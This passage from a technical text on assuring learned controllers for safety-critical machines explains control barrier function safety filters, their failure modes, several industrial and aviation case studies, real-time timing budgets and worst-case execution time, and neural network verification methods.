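The designer chooses α, which limits how quickly the car may use up its margin, h. If h starts at or above zero and the car always obeys this limit, h never becomes negative.

To turn the rule into a limit on acceleration u, note that the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u. The margin therefore changes at the rate

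dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the rule and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With d = 20 m, v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the margin is 20 − 10 = 10 metres. The permitted acceleration is at most 5 × (0.5 × 10/10 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The limit at the same speed for other distances is:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Limit on acceleration |
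|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | May speed up at 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | May hold its speed |
| 20 m | 10 m | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 12 m | 2 m | Must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | 0 m | Must brake at the full 5 m/s² |

If the AI proposes braking at 4 m/s² when the car is 20 metres away, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it proposes 1 m/s², the filter raises that to 2.5 m/s². If α were 1 per second, the car could hold its speed at 20 metres, but it would have to brake harder later. For a machine with several motors, the filter has to solve a small optimisation to find the permitted set of commands closest to what the AI proposed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is a main reference for this method.

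The filter needs no information about how the AI works, so the AI could be a neural network of any size. In this example, full braking always satisfies the rule if h is not already negative. The proof is therefore short, but it relies on the values of d, v and a.

### How filters fail

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 10 m/s. On a dry road, the filter requires braking at 4.5 m/s² or more, and the car stops in time. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. The filter calculated a positive margin when she stepped out because its model overestimated how hard the car could brake on that road.

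The formula also assumes that full braking starts instantly. Uber's software in Tempe let braking build up at no more than 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car in the example would take a second to reach full braking and would need 14.8 metres in total to stop, instead of 10. Slow actuators therefore require a larger margin, as do delays in sensing and computing.

Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. If a lorry is following so closely that braking harder than 3 m/s² would cause a rear-end collision, but avoiding the pedestrian requires 4.5 m/s², the filter's optimisation has no solution. Designers need to decide beforehand which constraint gives way. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses part of this problem by adapting the barrier function when the actuator limits change, although this cannot make the car brake harder than its brakes allow.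 In tests on adaptive cruise control, the method also reduced unnecessary caution.

A fault in a shared sensor can defeat the AI, the filter and the backup together. At Buncefield, a filter that used the stuck gauge would have calculated the same comfortable margin all night and approved every command to keep filling. Nothing would have triggered the backup, however good it was. A filter in a car has the same weakness if it gets its distances from the network that steers the car. Designers can subtract an allowance for measurement error from h, but no reasonable allowance would cover a pedestrian the network has missed. The filter therefore needs at least one sensor that does not fail in the same way as the AI's.

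A filter can also fail in a less obvious way, by intervening too much. Near the boundary, it can chatter, alternating rapidly between changing the AI's commands and leaving them alone. A cautious filter can also make the machine so slow or jerky that someone switches the filter off.

The filter will also fail more often if it has to intervene more often. If it fails on one demand in 10,000 and has to act 100 times a day, it will fail between three and four times a year. If it has to act once a month, it will fail about once in 800 years. So the quality of the AI still matters, even when it is not part of the safety proof, and an owner should record how often the filter acts.

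### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. The operators found this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a version that acted on its own.

Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system selects the most efficient combination that satisfies its safety constraints. It discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions. The data centre's local control system then checks the selected actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

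Gamble and Gao describe the AI as directly controlling the cooling, but the local system can reject any of its actions, so the arrangement seems closer to choosing set points within fixed limits. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically makes a smooth transition to a neutral state.

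At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than it had been before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Google had restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The developers' account does not include how often actions were rejected or the system returned to conventional control, which would be better evidence about safety than the savings. A data centre is also a relatively safe place to try this, because five minutes is ample time for a computer to check a command, and a cooling fault would usually damage equipment or interrupt services before it hurt anyone.

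### Running a distillation column

In Yokogawa's trial, the AI moved the valves of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons in tall columns. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, operators of one column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to do this.

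The AI learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to maximise a score. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including from times when something had gone wrong. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the engineers let it control the valves, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) still active. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

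The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that ENEOS had required at least 30 days entirely under AI control. The AI ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Announcing ENEOS's formal adoption of the system, Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had remained stable for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The system used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems related to the model.

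This is a good record for a learned controller in a hazardous industry, although all the evidence comes from the supplier and its customer. The steam saving is relative to people adjusting valves by hand, so some of it may come from automation in general. Four years is also only about 35,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that is too short to show that the AI fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate IEC 61511 lets assessors assume for an ordinary control system.

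ENEOS does not need to show a lower rate as long as its other protections are good enough for a controller that fails that often. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The six months in which the AI only gave advice were also a sensible precaution, because they exposed its choices to real conditions before it could act on them.

### Preventing fighter aircraft from hitting the ground

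In the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the complex controller is a human pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Verification cannot rule this out, but a simple automatic backup can often prevent the crash.

*Point of Recovery* (Shapiro) describes a system that takes control of an aircraft to keep it from crashing into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a crash and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G, and then returns control. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a turn of more than 8 G, and the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system recovered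 it less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The developers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system saves nobody if pilots switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system.

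The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. This showed how early an automatic recovery could start without seeming like an annoying false alarm. The system has to act between that point and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, a period called the nuisance budget. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but time worked better because a single equation could approximate the limit for different aircraft.

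Testers also had to decide who has the final say during a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, they first let the pilot override the recovery at any time, but then found that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. A human override is usually a safeguard, but it can be dangerous when the backup exists because the human may be confused.

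The ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft 1,670 times without a failure in tests that ended in 2010, and it entered service in 2014. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and that Israel's F-16s would get it too. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

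Auto GCAS will not prevent every crash. Its developers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident seen in the past, and an error in the map or the GPS position could make it fail. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helps the pilot anticipate it but could also help a reckless pilot fly closer to the limit. Still, its rescues in service are stronger evidence than a simulation or a proof on a model.

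Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes an AI that directly commanded the control surfaces and thrust of a modified F-16 to evade simulated missiles, while staying within the aircraft's structural and handling limits. Those limits do not stop the aircraft from flying into the ground, so an AI pilot needs a collision-avoidance system like Auto GCAS as much as a human does.

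### Foundation models behind a filter

Foundation models are harder to filter because they can influence the filter's information about the world as well as the machine's actions. Zheng and colleagues propose placing a Simplex layer beneath them. In this layer, a learned controller runs under a monitor, and a verified controller takes over if the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The monitor reacts at thresholds set by tests and enforces constraints derived from formal verification.

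The foundation model's role is to turn camera images and other readings into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and movements, which conventional software can check. Zheng and colleagues want each entry to include a label (such as "pedestrian"), the evidence for it, the place and time to which it applies, a measure of uncertainty, and the conditions in which the model is reliable. When these conditions do not hold, the model should report that it cannot make a reliable judgment.

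Reporting that an object is unknown helps only if the controller responds cautiously. Uber's self-driving software repeatedly labelled a woman in Tempe an unknown object but did not brake for her.

The proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested design, and its hardest problem is that the filter relies on the foundation model's description of the street. If the model leaves the pedestrian out, the filter will measure d to the next object behind her and approve the AI's speed. Zheng and colleagues recognise that errors in perception carry over into the description, and they advise against treating the description as the truth. For a vehicle, a reasonable precaution would be to have the filter measure distance independently of the model, using radar or lidar. The filter would then brake for anything solid in the car's path, even if the model had not identified it.

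## Fitting the controller into its time, computing and energy budget

A safety filter can choose the right command and still fail to prevent an accident if the command arrives too late. The car in the previous section needed 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s when braking at 5 m/s². It also keeps moving while its computer works, so the distance it really needs is

D = v·τ + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, and τ is the delay between a hazard coming into view and the brakes taking hold. With an average delay of 60 ms, the car typically covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake. With a worst-case delay of 300 ms, it can cover 3 metres.

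Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car. If the car starts braking after 60 ms, it stops 1.4 metres short of her. If it starts after 300 ms and brakes equally hard, it hits her at about 11 km/h. The assurer therefore has to calculate the stopping distance from the longest possible delay, and needs evidence of what that delay is.

### Dividing the deadline

The formula also gives the longest delay the car can afford. If its sensors reliably detect a person at 13 metres and braking takes 10, the remaining 3 metres allow 300 ms at 10 m/s. This is the end-to-end deadline, which designers divide among the stages between the hazard and the brakes. One possible division is:

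| Stage | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera frame, at 20 frames per second | 50 ms |
| Capturing the image and sending it to the computer | 30 ms |
| Inference (the network turns the image into a command) | 120 ms |
| Safety filter | 20 ms |
| Sending the command to the brakes | 10 ms |
| Brakes taking hold | 70 ms |
| Total | 300 ms |

Inference may get only a small share of a controller's cycle time. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned controllers at DIII-D, a US fusion experiment. One predicts bursts at the edge of the hot plasma and runs every 2 ms, but it has only 0.2 ms for inference because processing the measurements and commanding the equipment take up the rest of the cycle.

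Measuring inference alone can therefore be misleading. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested driving models on a full-size vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One model took 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds from camera to finished plan, partly because the software had to convert and transfer the images. Five of six models met the deadline on inference time, but only three met it on the 95th percentile of total time from camera to plan. On a 143-metre route, those three completed 14 of 15 trips. The two models with the highest benchmark scores missed the deadline and completed none of their ten trips. One missed it by only 4 ms, so lateness was probably not its only problem.

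Developers often publish latency figures that cover only part of a controller's response time. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that runs 32 times a second, but its reported latency is a median that excludes input preparation, data transfer and communication. Such a figure is reasonable for comparing models on the same computer, but an assurer needs to add the missing stages and find the worst-case total.

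Running the model on a remote server adds a network delay, which Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* as the network's latency plus the size of the data divided by the bandwidth. Three uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 3.6 million bits. Sending them takes 3.6 ms over a wired link at 1,000 megabits per second, but 180 ms over a wireless link at 20 megabits per second. If the wireless link drops out, the delay has no upper limit, so the machine needs something on board that can keep it safe.

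### Average, tail and worst-case time

The average response time describes a controller's typical performance. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of runs finish, but a controller that runs 1,000 times a second can still have about ten slower runs every second. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a network that predicts plasma instabilities responded within 16 microseconds in 99% of cycles, but its slowest response took 120 microseconds. Both times were well within the network's 1,000-microsecond cycle, but the test lasted only 20 seconds, and a longer one might have included a slower response.

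The worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. Engineers can estimate it in two main ways:

- **Static analysis** calculates the longest path through the compiled program from limits on its loops and a model of the processor. The result covers every input if the model is right, but it may be far longer than any real run.
- **Measurement** runs the program on the real processor with many inputs, takes the longest time and adds a margin. This is easier, but the tests may miss a rare combination of events.

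Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that processor features such as caches and branch prediction make it hard to bound a program's worst-case execution time. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading a number from it may take a few processor cycles, while reading it from main memory may take hundreds. Branch prediction lets the processor guess which instructions come next, and a wrong guess causes a delay. How long an instruction takes therefore depends on what the processor did before it.

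On a processor with several cores, interference from other programs can leave safety-critical software too little time to finish, as the aviation guidance in FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024) and EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) warns. Even if the safety filter has its own core, a camera program on another core can delay it by keeping the shared memory busy. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out that the task scheduler does not control this interference. The timing tests should therefore include the heaviest memory traffic the other cores can produce.

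Many neural networks perform the same arithmetic for every input, which makes their running time easier to bound. But they often run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose timing is harder to bound. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes of missed deadlines: jobs that the GPU cannot interrupt, variable execution times and competition for shared resources. For example, an urgent braking calculation may have to wait for a routine image-processing job.

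Researchers can calculate safe upper limits on how long some GPU programs take to run. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) controls the order in which parts of a program run, which reduced worst-case completion time by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods. But *DARIS* (2025) finds that methods based on worst-case times often waste capacity or give overly pessimistic limits.

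Safeguards against wrong answers can make late answers more likely. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) notes that TR 5469, the international report on AI in functional safety, suggests having several different networks vote on an answer. Voting may catch one network's mistake, but all the networks have to finish before the deadline, perhaps on the same GPU.

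### Sharing a processor

Even when engineers know the worst-case execution time (WCET) of every task, a task may finish late because it had to wait for others. Suppose a robot runs three tasks on one processor core, and each must finish before its next run is due. A higher-priority task interrupts a lower-priority one immediately.

| Task | Priority | WCET | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | High | 2 ms | 10 ms |
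| Position estimate | Medium | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Planner | Low | 50 ms | 100 ms |

The longest wait occurs when all three tasks become ready at once. The planner's response time R is its own execution time plus every interruption before it finishes:

R = 50 + ⌈R/10⌉ × 2 + ⌈R/40⌉ × 10

The brackets mean "round up", so ⌈R/10⌉ is the number of times the safety filter runs during R. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = 50 and put each result back into the formula until it stops changing:

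| R put into the formula | Safety filter | Position estimate | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 5 × 2 = 10 ms | 2 × 10 = 20 ms | 80 ms |
| 80 ms | 8 × 2 = 16 ms | 2 × 10 = 20 ms | 86 ms |
| 86 ms | 9 × 2 = 18 ms | 3 × 10 = 30 ms | 98 ms |
| 98 ms | 10 × 2 = 20 ms | 3 × 10 = 30 ms | 100 ms |
| 100 ms | 10 × 2 = 20 ms | 3 × 10 = 30 ms | 100 ms |

The planner just meets its 100 ms deadline. If its WCET were 51 ms, the same calculation would give 83, 99, 101 and finally 103 ms, and the planner would miss the deadline. The extra millisecond of work would delay it by three because the safety filter would run once more before the planner finished. The three tasks would still need only 96% of the processor's time, so a processor can miss deadlines even when it has spare capacity on average. A real system needs more margin because this calculation ignores the time the processor takes to switch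 between tasks.

Chen and colleagues showed how much scheduling can matter on the fusion computers. They ran a network 1,000 times a second on a core that it shared with four busy programs. Under ordinary scheduling, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and its slowest response took 10.7 seconds. With real-time priority, the same network on the same processor missed none, and its slowest response took 343 microseconds.

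The fastest arrangement can be less predictable than a slower one. When the same team ran 11 networks together on a GPU with different priorities, the smallest one responded within 61 microseconds in 99% of cycles, but the group missed more than 39,000 deadlines across the runs. Merging the networks raised the smallest one's 99th-percentile response time to 823 microseconds but eliminated the missed deadlines.

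### How slow robot foundation models are

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are foundation models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on computers small enough to fit in a robot. The median time per call ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor before optimisation, and from 114 ms to 17.9 seconds on an AMD computer.

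Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in latency. The number of steps a model takes to generate its actions mattered much more. Models that generate their actions or reasoning one token (a word fragment or number) at a time were the slowest. Four configurations produced different numbers of tokens for different scenes, and their latency varied by 12% to 122% across 24 images. An assurer who timed them on an easy scene could badly underestimate their worst-case latency.

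Most of these models produce actions in batches, called chunks. On the Jetson, 10 of 19 configurations generated actions as fast as the simulated robot used them, at 20 per second. But a chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds at that rate, so a robot that carries out the whole chunk may be following a plan based on an image more than 2.5 seconds old, even if the average time per action is low.

The effect of a delay depends on what the machine does in the meantime. In driving simulations by Huang and colleagues, one model had to meet a 500 ms deadline, and the car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late. It collided on 80–90% of routes. Collision rates stayed near normal when the camera image was instead frozen for up to 1 or 3 seconds while the speed and position data stayed current. Repeating an old command was evidently much worse than planning from an old image. However, a frozen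 image cannot show a pedestrian who has just stepped out, so the second result is weak evidence about sudden hazards.

Pausing a robot during inference can also lower its success rate. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested models on moving targets with an inference delay of 200 ms. On one task, with the target moving at 0.1 m/s, a model succeeded 48.5% of the time when the robot paused for each inference and 81.5% when inference overlapped with movement.

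Delay can also be more dangerous in unfamiliar conditions. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) tested a robot model in simulation with different camera angles and delays. It counted a safety violation when the robot knocked an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed too hard on something.

| | No added delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle used in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
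| Camera rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points at the familiar angle and 37 at the unfamiliar one. If the effects of the delay and the unfamiliar angle had simply added up, the figure for both together would have been 25%. A team that tested delay only at the usual camera angle, and new angles only on a fast computer, would have missed most of the danger. The experiment covers one model and one kind of change, but it is a strong reason to test delays and unfamiliar conditions together.

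### Reducing the work

Slowing the machine down is often the simplest way to fit the budget. At 5 m/s, the car stops in 2.5 metres instead of 10. If it still detects people at 13 metres, the delay before braking can be 2.1 seconds instead of 0.3. This makes the safety argument for the controller easier, but the machine does less work for its owner.

Another option is a smaller network or a quantised one, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. Xu and colleagues reduced one model's latency from 318 to 44 ms by combining compilation, faster software and 4-bit numbers. A smaller network is also usually easier to verify. But these changes can alter the controller's behaviour. With 4-bit numbers, the new actions differed in direction from the old ones by as much as about 22 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.93). Compilation alone could reverse a command to the robot's gripper. The assurer should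 therefore treat the faster version as a new controller and repeat the safety tests on it.

Engineers can also calculate the commands in advance and store them, so the machine only has to look them up. Lookup time is easy to bound, but the table can become too large. Four measurements with 100 possible values each need 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry. A fifth measurement raises this to 40 gigabytes. The assurer also has to show that commands are safe between the stored points, and engineers must recalculate the table if the machine changes.

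In model predictive control, the common form of optimisation-based control, a solver repeatedly improves a trial answer at every control step. Ordinary solvers may need many more repetitions in some situations than in others, but a certified solver has a proven limit on the number. For *EIQP* (2025), this limit depends only on the size of the problem, so it is the same whatever the measurements. The solver can also detect within this limit that no plan satisfies every constraint, which leaves time to switch to a backup.

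Certifying the running time used to make a solver much slower. In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) made their earlier certified method five times faster while keeping the guarantee, but the new method handles only problems whose constraints are fixed upper and lower limits on each variable.

A limit on the number of repetitions limits the running time only if the time per repetition is also limited. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) estimates the running time by dividing the largest number of arithmetic operations by the processor's average speed. This estimate is useful, but the processor may run below its average speed when it has to wait for memory. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) gives a more realistic picture by timing the solver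 on the drone's own chip, with test cases selected from regions of the possible flight conditions. However, because of the operating system, the work did not meet all the formal assumptions behind the bound.

An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer quickly and improves it until the deadline. For example, a route planner might first find any route and then look for shorter ones. This suits a variable deadline, but the first answer has to be safe and arrive in time. Later improvements must not shorten routes on average by taking them closer to people.

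The safety filter's computation also uses part of the time budget. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that calculates each correction in 11 ms, plus the time to detect objects, alongside a model that takes 243 ms per chunk. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a learned filter that takes about 220 ms per step because it compares 200 possible actions. Switching directly to a safe action takes about a fifth as long but interferes more with the task. The 220 ms filter would not fit into the car's 300 ms budget, because sensing, communication and the brakes already take 160 ms. The total would be 380 ms, even before adding time for the controller's inference.

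### A fast controller under a slow planner

Figure divides the work in its Helix 02 robot so that slow reasoning about goals does not delay the balance network. That network can keep running while the planner computes, but the plan it is following gradually becomes outdated as people move.

Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, calculates how long a robot may keep following a motion plan while a language model reasons. For each possible time to start braking, up to 10 seconds ahead, the robot predicts its path as it follows the plan and then brakes, adding margins for errors in its own movement and in its predictions of pedestrians' movement. The deadline is the latest of these times that keeps the path clear. A clock triggers the brakes at the deadline unless the robot has a new plan that passes the same check, so safety doesn't depend on how long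 the language model takes.

In live tests on a robot's computer, an older Jetson, the language model took between 26 and 93 seconds to interpret a sign or a delivery request. It generated 10 tokens a second when the computer was otherwise idle and 5.9 when the computer was also processing camera images. In simulation, longer reasoning reduced wrong decisions about signs from 25% to 1%, but on the busy computer it made too many missions late. For signs, a limit of 256 tokens met the targets for both wrong decisions and late missions.

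The simulated robot never collided with anyone while it was moving, but pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main simulated missions. Iqbal had programmed the pedestrians never to give way, so the figure is probably much higher than it would be among real people. Even so, the safety case has to cover where the robot stops. The margins are also based on how people moved in the calibration data, and a crowd leaving a building in an emergency may move differently.

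### Energy and memory

The Jetson AGX Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts. A 500 watt-hour battery powering only the computer would last 12.5 hours at 40 watts but less than four at 130, so owners have a good reason to limit its power. Liu and Thapa Magar point out that both power caps and overheating slow the GPU, which lengthens inference. A timing test on a cool computer at full power may therefore not apply when the computer is hot or its power is capped to save the battery. Engineers should measure the worst-case execution time (WCET) at the slowest processor speed they allow, and have the machine slow down or stop before the processor drops below that speed.

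Memory sets a stricter limit, because a model that does not fit cannot run at all. Huang and colleagues had to exclude a driving model from a computer with 48 gigabytes of memory because it needed 70. The usual software in the DIII-D control system limits each network to about 3 megabytes. Chen and colleagues describe an image network that exceeded this limit and had to run on a separate workstation. Moving a network to another computer solves the memory problem but adds a communication delay.

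### Bounded optimality

A designer with a fixed computer may want the best program that can run on it. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave this idea an exact definition. They contrast it with perfect rationality, which requires the best possible action at every moment and ignores the time needed to find it. A chess program could always find the right move and still be useless if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their bounded-optimal program is

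l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over every program l that can run on machine M

Here **E** is the set of environments the machine may meet, with a probability for each, and V is the average value of the results. "Argmax" means the program that makes V largest. If the deadline is fixed, the best of several decision procedures is the highest-quality one that finishes in time.

An uncertain deadline makes the choice harder. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, while B takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5. Running only B produces an answer half the time, for an average value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running A and then B gives A's answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and B's if it falls later:

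0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The averages are equal, so bounded optimality does not favor either program. But B alone has no answer ready 50% of the time, compared with 20% for A followed by B. This difference matters a great deal if a robot fails to brake when it has no answer.

A designer could give failures to brake a very large negative value, but the choice of program would still depend on the estimated probabilities. A rare hazard missing from **E** would not affect the choice. Even the best program for a slow computer may be unsafe. For a safety-critical machine, it makes more sense to exclude every program that fails the safety requirements and then choose the best of the rest. If none remains, the owner needs a faster computer or a less demanding task.

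### Perseverance's clearance check

NASA's Mars rover Perseverance uses a RAD750, a spacecraft processor that is very slow by modern standards, to plan routes around rocks. The planner checks many possible positions along each route. To predict exactly how the rover would sit at each one, it would have to repeatedly adjust the calculated positions of six wheels and a jointed suspension until they matched the ground. This would take too long, and the time would vary with the terrain.

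Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, replaced this calculation with a worst-case bound:

1. For each wheel, draw a box around every place where it might touch the ground.
2. Find the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. Use these heights to calculate the most extreme tilt and suspension angles, and the lowest position of the rover's underside.
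4. Reject the position if any of these extremes breaks a safety limit.

The calculation has no repeated steps, so it takes the same time on any terrain, typically 10–15 ms on the RAD750. The bound may reject a safe position, but it should never accept an unsafe one.

That guarantee assumes an accurate map of the ground. In noise-free simulations, the rover's true state always stayed within the calculated limits. On a real test rover, camera errors meant that the state stayed within the limits in 98.74% of samples over 130 metres of driving. Adding a margin of 15 mm to the ground heights raised this figure to 100% on the same drives. A different camera or rougher ground might need a larger margin.

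The bound also improved on the method used by earlier rovers, which kept the whole vehicle away from rocks it could have driven over. In simulations with rocks covering 10% of the ground, a planner based on the older method reached its goal in 40% of runs. The new planner succeeded in at least 95%, even with 15% coverage. Its success rate fell sharply at 20% coverage, although a planner using the exact calculation still always found a route. This limitation was acceptable for the mission because most of the landing site had less than 15% coverage and nobody could repair the rover after a collision.

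## Proving properties of a learned controller

Perseverance's clearance check bounds every way the rover could settle on the ground, without working out which one it will take. Engineers can bound a neural network's output in a similar way. A test runs the network on one input at a time, while a formal proof covers every input in a set. The claim to prove is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. For the braking car, X might contain every distance up to 20 metres and every speed from 10 to 15 m/s, and Y every command to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

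### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each part. Here x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) does too, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose. ReLU(x + 1) reaches 2 only when x = 1, and ReLU(x) is then 1, not 0.

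Splitting the range at x = 0 gives two simpler cases:

- If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1. Keeping the linear terms, so that x cancels, matters as much as the case split. Interval arithmetic on the second case alone would still give a range of 0 to 2, so it could not prove a safety limit of y ≤ 1.5, which the network satisfies.

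Every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may need such a split, so k of them can produce 2^k cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Some combinations can never occur, and a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign, such as ReLU(x + 1) here, needs no split. Even so, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the method.

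### NP-completeness and ACAS Xu

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying neural networks is an NP-complete problem. It is therefore as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. In one of these, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all of a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C".

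Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT puzzles into ReLU networks. Half of each network checks the puzzle's conditions, treating 1 as true and 0 as false. The other half rejects any input between 0 and 1. One expression that could do this is x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. This result applies to the hardest networks, and a particular controller may be much easier to verify.

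The best-known early case study was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to score five possible pieces of advice from five measurements of two aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could verify these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then corrects them later. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed.

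The original ACAS Xu runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The fastest tools now avoid most of the splitting by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the small example, ReLU(x) never falls below the line s·x for any slope s between 0 and 1, so

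y ≤ (x + 1) − s·x ≤ 2 − s

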